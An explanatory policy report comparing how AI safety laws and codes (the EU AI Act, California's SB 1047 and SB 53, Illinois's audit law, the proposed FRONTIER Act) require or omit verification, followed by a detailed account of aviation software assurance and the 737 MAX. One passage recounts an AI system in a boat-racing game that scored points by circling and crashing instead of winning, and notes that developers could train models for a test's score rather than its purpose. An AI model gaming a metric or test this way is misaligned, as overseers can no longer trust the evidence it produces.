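Under the Code's safety and security chapter, each signatory writes its own framework and decides what level of risk it will accept, much as in California. But it must analyse four named risks for every model: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying the decision to release each model.

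Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running their own tests. The first of two exceptions covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the signatory searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It may still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, though it gives signatories less reason to help end the shortage.

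The Code therefore calls for outsiders to examine the model, but developers assess for themselves whether they have followed their frameworks. An evaluator in Europe might find that a model gives dangerous help with a virus and never learn whether the company ignored its own warnings. In Illinois, outside auditors examine the company instead, and they might find that it followed every procedure without ever testing the model.

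The EU has a stronger regulator. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lets the Commission investigate but does not require it to test every model.

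#### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

A different part of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its requirements include an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and it leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements that standard covers. American water law works similarly, but the EU set the legal duty before the standards were ready, and they are late.

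The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, began only at the end of October 2025. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties because companies would otherwise have had to comply without the standards. The date for listed uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and that for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

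The delay gives the standards bodies time to define what an assessor should measure. Until the new dates, developers have no duty under this part of the Act to show that these systems are accurate or robust. Even then, most developers of systems for the listed uses will assess themselves. The delay did not change Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

### The federal bill

On September 15, 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had endorsed the bill's proposal for third-party assessments, the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate of this kind.

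The bill contains both kinds of audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a "large" developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance with the developer's own framework. The terms closely resemble Illinois's, but the auditor would also have access to staff and systems. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Every framework would have to meet them, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. That would prevent the emptiest promises if the department set the minimum high enough.

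A second duty would apply to "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the department and the developer at the same time. The table compares this duty with the laws already passed.

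| Element | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Code | FRONTIER Act, second duty (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Mainly the company's own framework | Mainly the company's own framework | State-of-the-art evaluation, with risk limits the company sets | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Evidence | Company reports and incident notices | Company documents and internal controls | Model tests and company reports | Records, safeguards and continuing monitoring |
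| Method | Not specified | "Generally accepted" auditing standards | Testing rules in the Code | Each assessor's plan, approved by the government |
| Checker | No outside checker required | Independent auditor, every year | External evaluators, with two exceptions | Licensed assessor, at least every six months |
| Access | What the company publishes or submits | Reasonably necessary materials | The model; regulators can demand more | Unredacted records, staff and systems |
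| Consequence | Fines; up to $1 million per violation in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Fines for obstruction; emergency orders |

The bill is the most complete of these on paper, but its criterion is hard to apply. It treats safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an assessor estimates a 0.1 percent chance that a model contributes to a million deaths, or 1,000 expected deaths. If the assessor also expects the model to save 2,000 lives through new medicines, it passes. Another competent assessor might halve the medical benefit, double the risk and fail the same model. Nobody can measure any of these numbers with much confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls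 even building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want "notoriously difficult".

The bill deals with this partly through licensing. Each would-be assessor must submit a plan listing its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the department may license the assessor only after finding every part of the plan adequate. This could make the criterion much more precise. But two licensed assessors could still use different tests, and the developer chooses which one to hire. The department could reduce these differences when it writes the minimum requirements for assessments, as the bill requires it to do.

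A very large developer could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing an assessment, denying access or failing to respond to a report, but the section lists no fine for an inadequate result. If an assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model's development or use. If a model falls short without posing an imminent risk, the developer must describe what it will do, and the assessor gives an opinion on whether that is enough.

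The bill's incident-reporting rules are stricter than California's. It would require any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control to be reported within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The concern about records is justified, because the bill requires companies to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, but its audit provisions do not require them to log safety decisions as they make them. An assessor who arrives six months after a release may have to rely on people's memories.

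According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan listed no further action as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

The sponsors want a uniform national standard for auditing and reporting to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. If Congress passes the bill and overrides state law, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit starts. If federal and state rules coexist instead, Illinois's law lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime also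 requires independent audits.

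## Why do the authors of these documents leave verification out?

Drafters rarely record why they left something out, so most explanations for the missing checks are inferences. California is the main exception. In 2024 its legislature passed a frontier AI bill that required audits, but the governor vetoed it. The legislature passed a weaker bill in 2025, and a committee listed what legislators had cut from it. There are seven common explanations. Several can be true at once, and each fits some documents better than others.

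### Agreement is easier on vague words

People who disagree about what fairness requires can all sign a document that calls for fair AI, but they would have to choose one definition to write a test for it. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job, and hiring software picks exactly those 80 people. It makes no errors for either sex, so it passes a test of equal error rates. It fails a test of equal selection rates, because it picks 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. A committee that wrote either test into its guidelines might lose the members who preferred the other.

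In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) notes that AI principles had seemingly converged on a set much like the four classic principles of medical ethics, but he argues that this consensus hides deep political and normative disagreement. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed 84 guidelines and found the same words used with different meanings, which supports his argument.

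Mittelstadt also argues that such principles may work less well in AI than in medicine because AI development lacks four things medicine has: common aims and fiduciary duties (duties to put the patient's interests first); a professional history with its own norms; proven methods for putting principles into practice; and robust legal and professional accountability. "Do no harm" is about as vague as "AI must be safe", but a doctor who harms a patient through carelessness can lose a lawsuit or a licence, while most AI engineers aren't licensed. The argument shows that adopting medicine's principles doesn't give AI developers medicine's checks. It is less useful for explaining why the people who wrote AI principles added no checks of their own.

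The need for agreement does not seem to be the main cause. Many organisations have written their own ethical charters for AI, and they should be able to write precisely because they need nobody else's agreement. Yet *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a paper on internal auditing, reports that critics find AI principles vague, with little or no means of accountability. Large groups can also agree on detail when they want to, as both chambers of California's legislature did in 2024.

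### Nobody has an accepted measure

Drafters can't set a pass mark for "safe" or "robust" if specialists don't agree on how to measure either. After the 2024 veto, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to human abilities.

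The problem remained a year later. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal law line by line. She found no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. She also found that the proposal never defines "severe risk", although its sections on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

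The EU AI Act has a similar gap. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that it sets no accuracy threshold and no method of checking. A developer could arguably comply by supplying a heat map of the words that supposedly influenced an answer, even if the map misrepresents what happened inside the system.

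The lack of measures explains why documents omit the criterion and the method, but it explains the absence of the other elements of a verifiable obligation much less well. A legislature can give inspectors a right of entry or set a deadline for an audit report without a science of robustness. Some measures also exist already. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for measuring bias, for robustness within stated bounds, and for showing that a model has a particular capability. Few documents set pass marks even for these, so missing measures can't be the only reason.

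### The technology changes faster than rules can

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Both Californian bills set a threshold for training compute, which advances in the technology can make outdated. Bommasani and colleagues describe how, within months of the veto, developers made large gains by having models compute for longer while answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before. A dangerous model could therefore fall below a threshold that once seemed safe.

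Updating a binding rule is also slow. Khan notes that American federal agencies must announce a proposed change, take comments and give reasons for it.

Legislators' standard answer to this problem is to put the procedure in the statute and let an agency update the numbers. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of pesticides, which American regulators re-evaluate as the science changes. Under the vetoed bill, a state agency would have revised the computing threshold every year.

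The second bill, SB 53, at first let the attorney general change by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, which the legislature may ignore. If speed had been their main concern, they would have kept the power. Under the final text, reproduced by AGORA, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify who the law covers, but nobody has to consider whether outsiders can verify the companies' safety claims.

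Much of the detail these documents omit also changes slowly. An auditor's independence and right to see records will matter as much for the next model as for this one.

### The evidence is confidential

Evidence about a frontier model can include trade secrets, security weaknesses and details that might help somebody build a weapon. Business groups made this objection to SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the risk summaries that companies send to the state. Legislators had already taken companies' assessments of internal use out of the public disclosure requirements.

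Confidentiality is a good reason to limit publication, but an inspector can read a document without publishing it. The vetoed bill would have given auditors the unredacted materials they needed and let the attorney general see the full audit report on request, while the public would have received a redacted copy. Bommasani and colleagues say that companies can give sensitive commercial information to a government "at little risk" if the government keeps it secure.

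Secrecy can weaken a check even when a document specifies it. Khan warns that OpenAI's proposed grounds for redaction are "broad enough to absorb almost anything", and that its proposed audits would not test whether the redactions were justified. She suggests filing an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator.

### Regulators lack staff and skill

A legislature has little reason to order inspections that nobody can carry out. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to submit every frontier model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, for evaluation before release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the strength of the check would depend on CAISI's staffing. Khan adds that the government currently lacks model access, the latest testing methods and the talent that developers have, and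 that the certified private assessors in the proposal don't exist yet.

But a shortage of skill can't explain why some governments hire skilled testers and give them no power to enforce anything, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute.

A state with few experts can also make developers hire auditors, as Illinois did. Khan thinks a government-run system might be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier labs to assess. A state may lack experts partly because its laws don't require verification, since a legislature is unlikely to pay for inspectors to enforce a duty it hasn't created.

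### Companies resist checks that could bind them

A company can fail a precise test, so it has reason to prefer duties it can interpret for itself. California's two bills offer the most direct evidence, but commentators disagree about which provisions the second bill dropped from the first. Seth and Sankarapu write that SB 53 dropped the first bill's third-party safety determination, "kill switch" and civil penalties. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* traces the kill switch and the audits to proposals from earlier in the same legislative session. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both chambers passed it, with SB 53 as enacted.

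| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (enacted, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Company's safety document | Objective and detailed enough for a third party to tell whether the company followed it | Describes the company's approach to ten topics |
| Test records | Detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and results |
| Third-party audit | Every year from January 1, 2026 | None; the company describes how it uses third parties |
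| Shutdown | Ability to promptly stop training and all copies the developer controls | No duty |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, if a violation does harm or poses an imminent risk | $1 million per violation, whether or not anyone is hurt |

The legislature dropped the audit and the shutdown duty but kept civil penalties, so Seth and Sankarapu are wrong about the penalties. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with the bill once a year. The developer, not the auditor, would have assessed each model before release. The shutdown duty in Steptoe's account comes from SB 1047, a bill from the previous session.

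The maximum fines in SB 1047 and SB 53 are hard to compare because they cover different violations. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first violation started at about $10 million. But that fine applied only if the violation harmed people or property, involved theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that only skipped its audit would probably have faced a court order instead. SB 53 has a much smaller fine for large developers, but it also applies when they fail to publish a document or follow a framework, even if the failure harms no one.

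The accounts by Seth and Sankarapu and by Steptoe overlook that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirement for companies to write their safety rules so that an outsider could readily check whether they had followed them. This change matters at least as much for verification as what those accounts discuss. A promise to review risks "where appropriate" would have been hard to defend under SB 1047, but SB 53 allows it.

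#### What the cuts show

An earlier version of SB 53 also required independent audits, starting in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Those changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who may include outside testers and auditors. The committee had passed the bill 10–0 before the changes, so disagreement among its members does not explain the removal of the audits. Even after the changes, the three business groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

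This is strong evidence that opposition removed specific checks, though the list doesn't show who objected to which one. The veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered models by size rather than by how people use them, and because it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He may have had other reasons, but he doesn't object to audits in the passages that the committee reprints.

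Companies also disagree with each other and change their positions. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. By June 2026, OpenAI was proposing annual independent audits under federal law. So the explanation can't simply be that companies oppose all outside checks.

A narrower version is that companies accept audits of their own policies but resist anyone who could stop a release. OpenAI's proposal fits this explanation, because it would not let CAISI block a model. But eight days later, according to Khan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail the tests.

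Company resistance is unlikely to be the whole reason that these documents omit verification. Binding provisions on evaluation are also rare in the places that Schwab and colleagues studied, which have no frontier developer of their own, although foreign developers and local businesses that use AI can still lobby there.

#### The incentive gradient

Seth and Sankarapu offer a broader theory, the "incentive gradient", in which three pressures favour quick tests of a model's behaviour over slower study of its internal workings. Companies want to release products quickly, countries want to keep up with their rivals, and simple stand-in measures are easier to use than deep ones. Once one law accepts behavioural tests as evidence, the drafters of the next law are likely to copy it.

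The theory is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it. It says that the term names a pattern, not a cause, and that the feedback from one law to the next is inferred. It has no data over time to show that the gap is widening, and only four of its 21 rows were checked against the primary legal text. It also has no interviews with drafters or comparisons of successive drafts, which could show whether these pressures changed what drafters wrote. Even if the theory is right, it mainly explains why laws accept weak evidence, not why so many documents require none.

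### The detail is meant to come later

Lawmakers often set a duty first and leave others to work out how to check compliance. The EU did this for high-risk AI systems, and had to postpone the duties because the technical standards were late. SB 1047 had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its audits would have started in January 2026, but the state agency had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors. For up to a year, auditors might have had nothing more specific to follow than "best practices".

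Courts could have supplied some of the detail. SB 1047 directed judges to consider whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models, so the more careful companies would have gradually raised the standard for the rest.

Vague principles can also give a company's internal auditors a starting point. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposes using them as a "North Star" until formal standards exist. The auditors would list the ways a product might fail to meet each principle, then investigate those risks before release.

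Lawmakers who intend to add detail later usually say who will write it, and often by when. SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to write minimum standards for companies' frameworks. It lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but it doesn't let the office regulate what the frameworks contain.

Leaving the details for later is riskier when a new law replaces an old one. OpenAI's proposal would override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if Congress overrode those laws before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones could function.

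### The case for leaving verification out

Some authors may have been right to wait. Bommasani and colleagues quote an international scientific report on the "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face. If they act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared, or make the risk impossible to reduce. The first risk applies directly to tests. If a legislature had set a pass mark on multiple-choice exams, a standard measure of AI ability, it would have relied on a measure that the Californian experts say may poorly reflect how models perform in use.

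Legal scholars make a more general argument for regulating through broad duties, an approach they call principles-based regulation. A detailed rule is written for the cases its drafter foresaw, so it catches some harmless conduct, misses some harmful conduct and lets lawyers find ways around its wording. Under a principle, the company, which knows its product best, has to work out what the goal requires, and a regulator can object to conduct that nobody predicted. This approach suits an industry with few companies and fast-changing products, where a detailed rule might apply to only a handful of decisions before it went out of date.

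Seth and Sankarapu accept that the lack of verification may be partly deliberate. Many of the documents they studied call for a sound process, such as documented risk management and traceable tests, because regulators in other fields have found complete verification unattainable. But they argue that, for the most severe risks, some legal texts still contain claims that a sound process cannot establish.

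An early metric can also do harm, because people and AI systems learn to satisfy the metric instead of its purpose. The committee's analysis of SB 53 describes an experiment by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, in which an AI system learned to play a boat-racing video game. The system found that it could score more points by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning the race. A developer that needed a high score on a single published test could similarly end up training its models for the score instead of the test's purpose. Once companies and regulators have built their procedures around a test, it is hard to replace, even when everyone knows its faults. Bommasani and colleagues similarly note that early technical choices about the internet persisted despite emerging risks.

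These are good reasons not to write one permanent test into a statute, but much weaker reasons to leave out who checks compliance, what access they get and what happens when a company fails. Principles-based regulation needs a supervisor who can see what a company did and make it justify its choices, perhaps even more than detailed rules do. The Californian experts used the evidence dilemma to argue for collecting more evidence, and called third-party risk assessment "essential". According to the committee, the audits that legislators cut from SB 53 were in line with that advice.

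Governance documents also stay vague about risks that can be measured. Companies can already measure differences in error rates between groups, yet few governments set a limit. Bommasani and colleagues note that Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but the US required seat belts in new cars only in 1968, after years of debate and opposition from carmakers. They also describe how Exxon's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. The Exxon case shows why regulators shouldn't rely on a company's word that a risk can't be measured, though Bommasani and colleagues don't accuse AI companies of the same motives.

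Precise rules can work, too. California requires each stair to be at most 7.5 inches high and at least 10 inches deep. Officials revised the building code through long trial and error while builders kept building houses.

### How much each explanation accounts for

The lack of accepted measures accounts for more of the missing verification than any other cause. This explanation fits both binding and voluntary documents, in places with and without large AI companies. It also explains why so many documents name a type of test but give no pass mark.

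Company resistance ranks second among the explanations. It covers fewer documents, but unlike the lack of measures, it can explain why auditors, access and penalties are missing. It is also the only explanation supported by a list of specific checks that legislators removed after objections, and it fits the pledges that companies wrote or negotiated themselves.

The third-strongest explanation is that drafters plan to add detail later. It ranks third because it accounts for the EU's high-risk rules and part of Illinois's audit law but not SB 53. The fourth, only slightly weaker, is that vague wording is easier to agree on. This probably explains much of the early international guidance, but it is a poor explanation for documents with a single author.

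The other three reasons explain less. Shortages of staff and skill limit what governments can inspect themselves, but legislators can require private audits. Rapid change is a reason to keep numbers out of statutes, but not to leave out a procedure for setting them. Confidentiality explains the least, because SB 1047 had already set out a way for auditors to read material withheld from the public.

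## How does aviation turn a safety goal into evidence?

Aviation regulators turn the goal of safe aircraft into requirements for each system on board. A manufacturer has to rank every failure it can foresee by the harm it could do, then show that the most harmful failures are the rarest. Engineers can often use tests and service records to estimate how frequently pumps, wires and sensors fail. They can't do this for software at the very low failure rates regulators demand, so regulators accept evidence of how the manufacturer wrote and checked the software.

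### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the design of American airliners. Its main rule on their systems is 14 CFR 25.1309. The current text, published in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect in September 2024. It requires that a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type.

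Engineers need a number to calculate with. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) equates "extremely improbable" with an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, and allows higher probabilities for less harmful failures. The table adds the matching software assurance levels, which run from A to E according to SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. The last two columns give the number of objectives that software must meet at each level, as counted in a talk by the computer scientist John Rushby (2017).

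| Worst effect of a failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | About 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | About 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | About 10⁻³ (no calculation required) | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those accidents came from faults in aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one per ten million hours for all system faults together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so they assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit,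 or one per billion flight hours.

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. It says it has kept the numbers because systems designed this way continue to be acceptably safe in service. It also warns manufacturers not to rely on the calculated probability alone. A probability of one in ten billion does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can occur. With narrow exceptions, the ban on single failures applies however unlikely the failure seems. Manufacturers may propose another way of showing compliance, but they have to convince the FAA that it works.

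### From a hazard to a test record

Suppose engineers are designing a jet with thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Early in the design, they carry out a functional hazard assessment, asking what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed or operated at the wrong moment. If a reverser stays shut on a long runway, the pilots still have wheel brakes, so the effect may be minor. If it opens in flight, the pilots could lose control, so the engineers class that failure as catastrophic.

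Since no single failure may open the reverser in flight, the engineers give it two independent locks. The second lock might jam open without anyone noticing, and the 2024 rule allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a hidden failure is present. If the lock jams about once in 100,000 flight hours, mechanics have to check it every 100 hours, because 100 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000. The first lock may then fail no more than once in a million hours, which gives a combined probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer also has to show that adding another safeguard was impractical. The 100-hour check becomes a mandatory part of the maintenance instructions, and an inspector can ask an airline for the records.

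A computer controls the first lock. Engineers can estimate how often its electronics will fail, but not how often its program will. The program doesn't wear out, and fails only in situations that its programmers got wrong. The engineers therefore assign the program Level A instead of a failure rate.

The levels belong to DO-178C, a software standard from the American body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reports that they completed the standard in 2011 and regulators recognised it in 2013. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, says that a manufacturer using the standard should satisfy all the objectives for its software's level and produce records that demonstrate this.

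One typical objective is that the software's requirements agree with those of the system it controls. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires an independent check for 12 more objectives than Level B does. *What is DO-178C*, a page by the engineering software company Ansys, says independence means that the checker did not produce the item. The checker can still work for the same manufacturer. Some published summaries count three fewer independent checks at each level than Rushby does.

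#### Traceability

At Level A, every system requirement must lead through two layers of software requirements to the source code and to tests. The links must also work in reverse, so that an engineer can find the requirement behind any piece of code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that code without a requirement counts against the manufacturer even if it works correctly.

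For the reverser, the system requirement might be that the lock stays closed in flight. The software requirement might then be that the computer releases the lock only if the left wheels carry weight, the right wheels carry weight and the pilot has pulled the reverse lever. A tester writes four tests from that requirement.

| Test | Weight on left wheels | Weight on right wheels | Lever pulled | Required result |
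|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Stay locked |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Stay locked |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Stay locked |

#### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, which test 1 could do alone. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 4 do. Level A requires "modified condition/decision coverage", meaning that the tests show each condition changing the outcome by itself, which takes all four tests.

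Suppose a programmer wrote "left or right wheels" where the requirement says "left and right". Tests 1 and 4 would pass. Test 2 would fail, because the program would release the lock with only the right wheels on the ground, as might happen in a crosswind landing. A good tester would probably write test 2 at any level, but if it were missing, only the Level A measurement would reveal the gap.

The record of test 2 identifies the requirement, the version of the program, the inputs, the expected and actual results, and the people who ran and reviewed the test. An FAA engineer can follow the links between the hazard and this record in either direction. Zietsman lists four other kinds of evidence under DO-178C: review records, analysis records, traceability data and evidence about the development process.

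If the manufacturer later changes the aircraft, it must at least check whether the change affects the safety assessment. A companion standard, DO-330, has a similar rule for software tools that automate part of the checking. If a tool's operating environment changes, the manufacturer has to show that the earlier approval still holds.

### Why testing alone cannot show one in a billion

In practice, a manufacturer cannot skip most of this work by running the software until it has demonstrated the required failure rate. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explained why in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

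Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). Testers who have seen no failures want to know the highest failure rate that is still believable. By convention, they rule out any rate that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The limit is therefore the rate at which

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

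If a program runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 hours. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to log that many hours, and a single failure would leave the rate unproven.

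Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. They calculated that the first failure would take, on average, more than a million years to appear with one copy of the system under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli also examined several shortcuts. Testers can sometimes run a program faster than it would run in service, but a flight-control computer already handles ten or more inputs a second and typically has little capacity to spare. Another shortcut is to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trends for six such programs until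 each reached the target. Finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Redundancy works much better for hardware than for software. In a set of three computers, two can outvote one with a broken part, because parts usually break at different times, but three copies of one program make the same mistake at the same time. Butler and Finelli doubt that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. They argue that nobody can demonstrate such independence by experiment at these very low failure rates, and that experiments with multiple versions support their doubts.

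Littlewood, a British specialist in software reliability, similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". Even the 3/n bound is generous, since it assumes that test conditions match those in service and that nobody changes the program. Strictly speaking, fixing a bug creates a new program with no test hours.

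### What evidence about the process proves

The FAA accepts "development assurance" for complex systems because testers cannot identify or test every possible state of such a system. Development assurance means planned steps to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. These steps must be more rigorous for systems whose failure could have worse effects.

Critics can fairly object that meeting all 71 objectives doesn't prove that software fails less than once in a billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes DO-178C's reason for giving no guidance on predicting failure rates from data about a program's development: "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Rushby adds that if meeting the Level A objectives makes a convincing case for safety, meeting the lower levels' objectives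 must make a weaker one, but there is no accepted measure of how much weaker.

DO-178C also gives little explanation of why its objectives should make software safe, so Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument. They found that it relies on a separate safety process and on the system's requirements. Compliance with DO-178C can therefore show that a program matches its requirements, but other people must get those requirements right.

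The best defence of process evidence is aviation's safety record, but that record also reflects pilot training, maintenance, backup systems and lessons from past accidents. It is hard to say how much of it is due to DO-178C, so the objection is correct about failure rates. Process evidence is still valuable because it finds real errors, such as the wrong "or" in the reverser program, and the ban on catastrophic single failures limits the damage from some of the errors it misses.

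### When the manufacturer's staff act for the regulator

Federal law lets the FAA delegate the checking of this evidence. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's own employees, known as authorised representatives, review evidence and approve much of it on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft better than most government engineers could, and they can examine the evidence as it is produced. But their pay and careers depend on a company that wants its aircraft approved quickly.

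At Boeing, the lead administrator of this programme was also a company vice president, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A dedicated FAA office supervised the company.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, as the twelfth variant of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Two 737 MAXs later crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

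The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some situations. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, a false reading from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly.

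Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, but this rule doesn't cover lower grades, so Boeing could rely on one sensor. Boeing based the grade on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

FAA guidance still allows manufacturers to count on pilots in this way. The agency considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the warning signs are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, engineers may assume the pilots will respond successfully. The FAA tells them to verify, in a simulator if necessary, that pilots will recognise the signs and can act in time.

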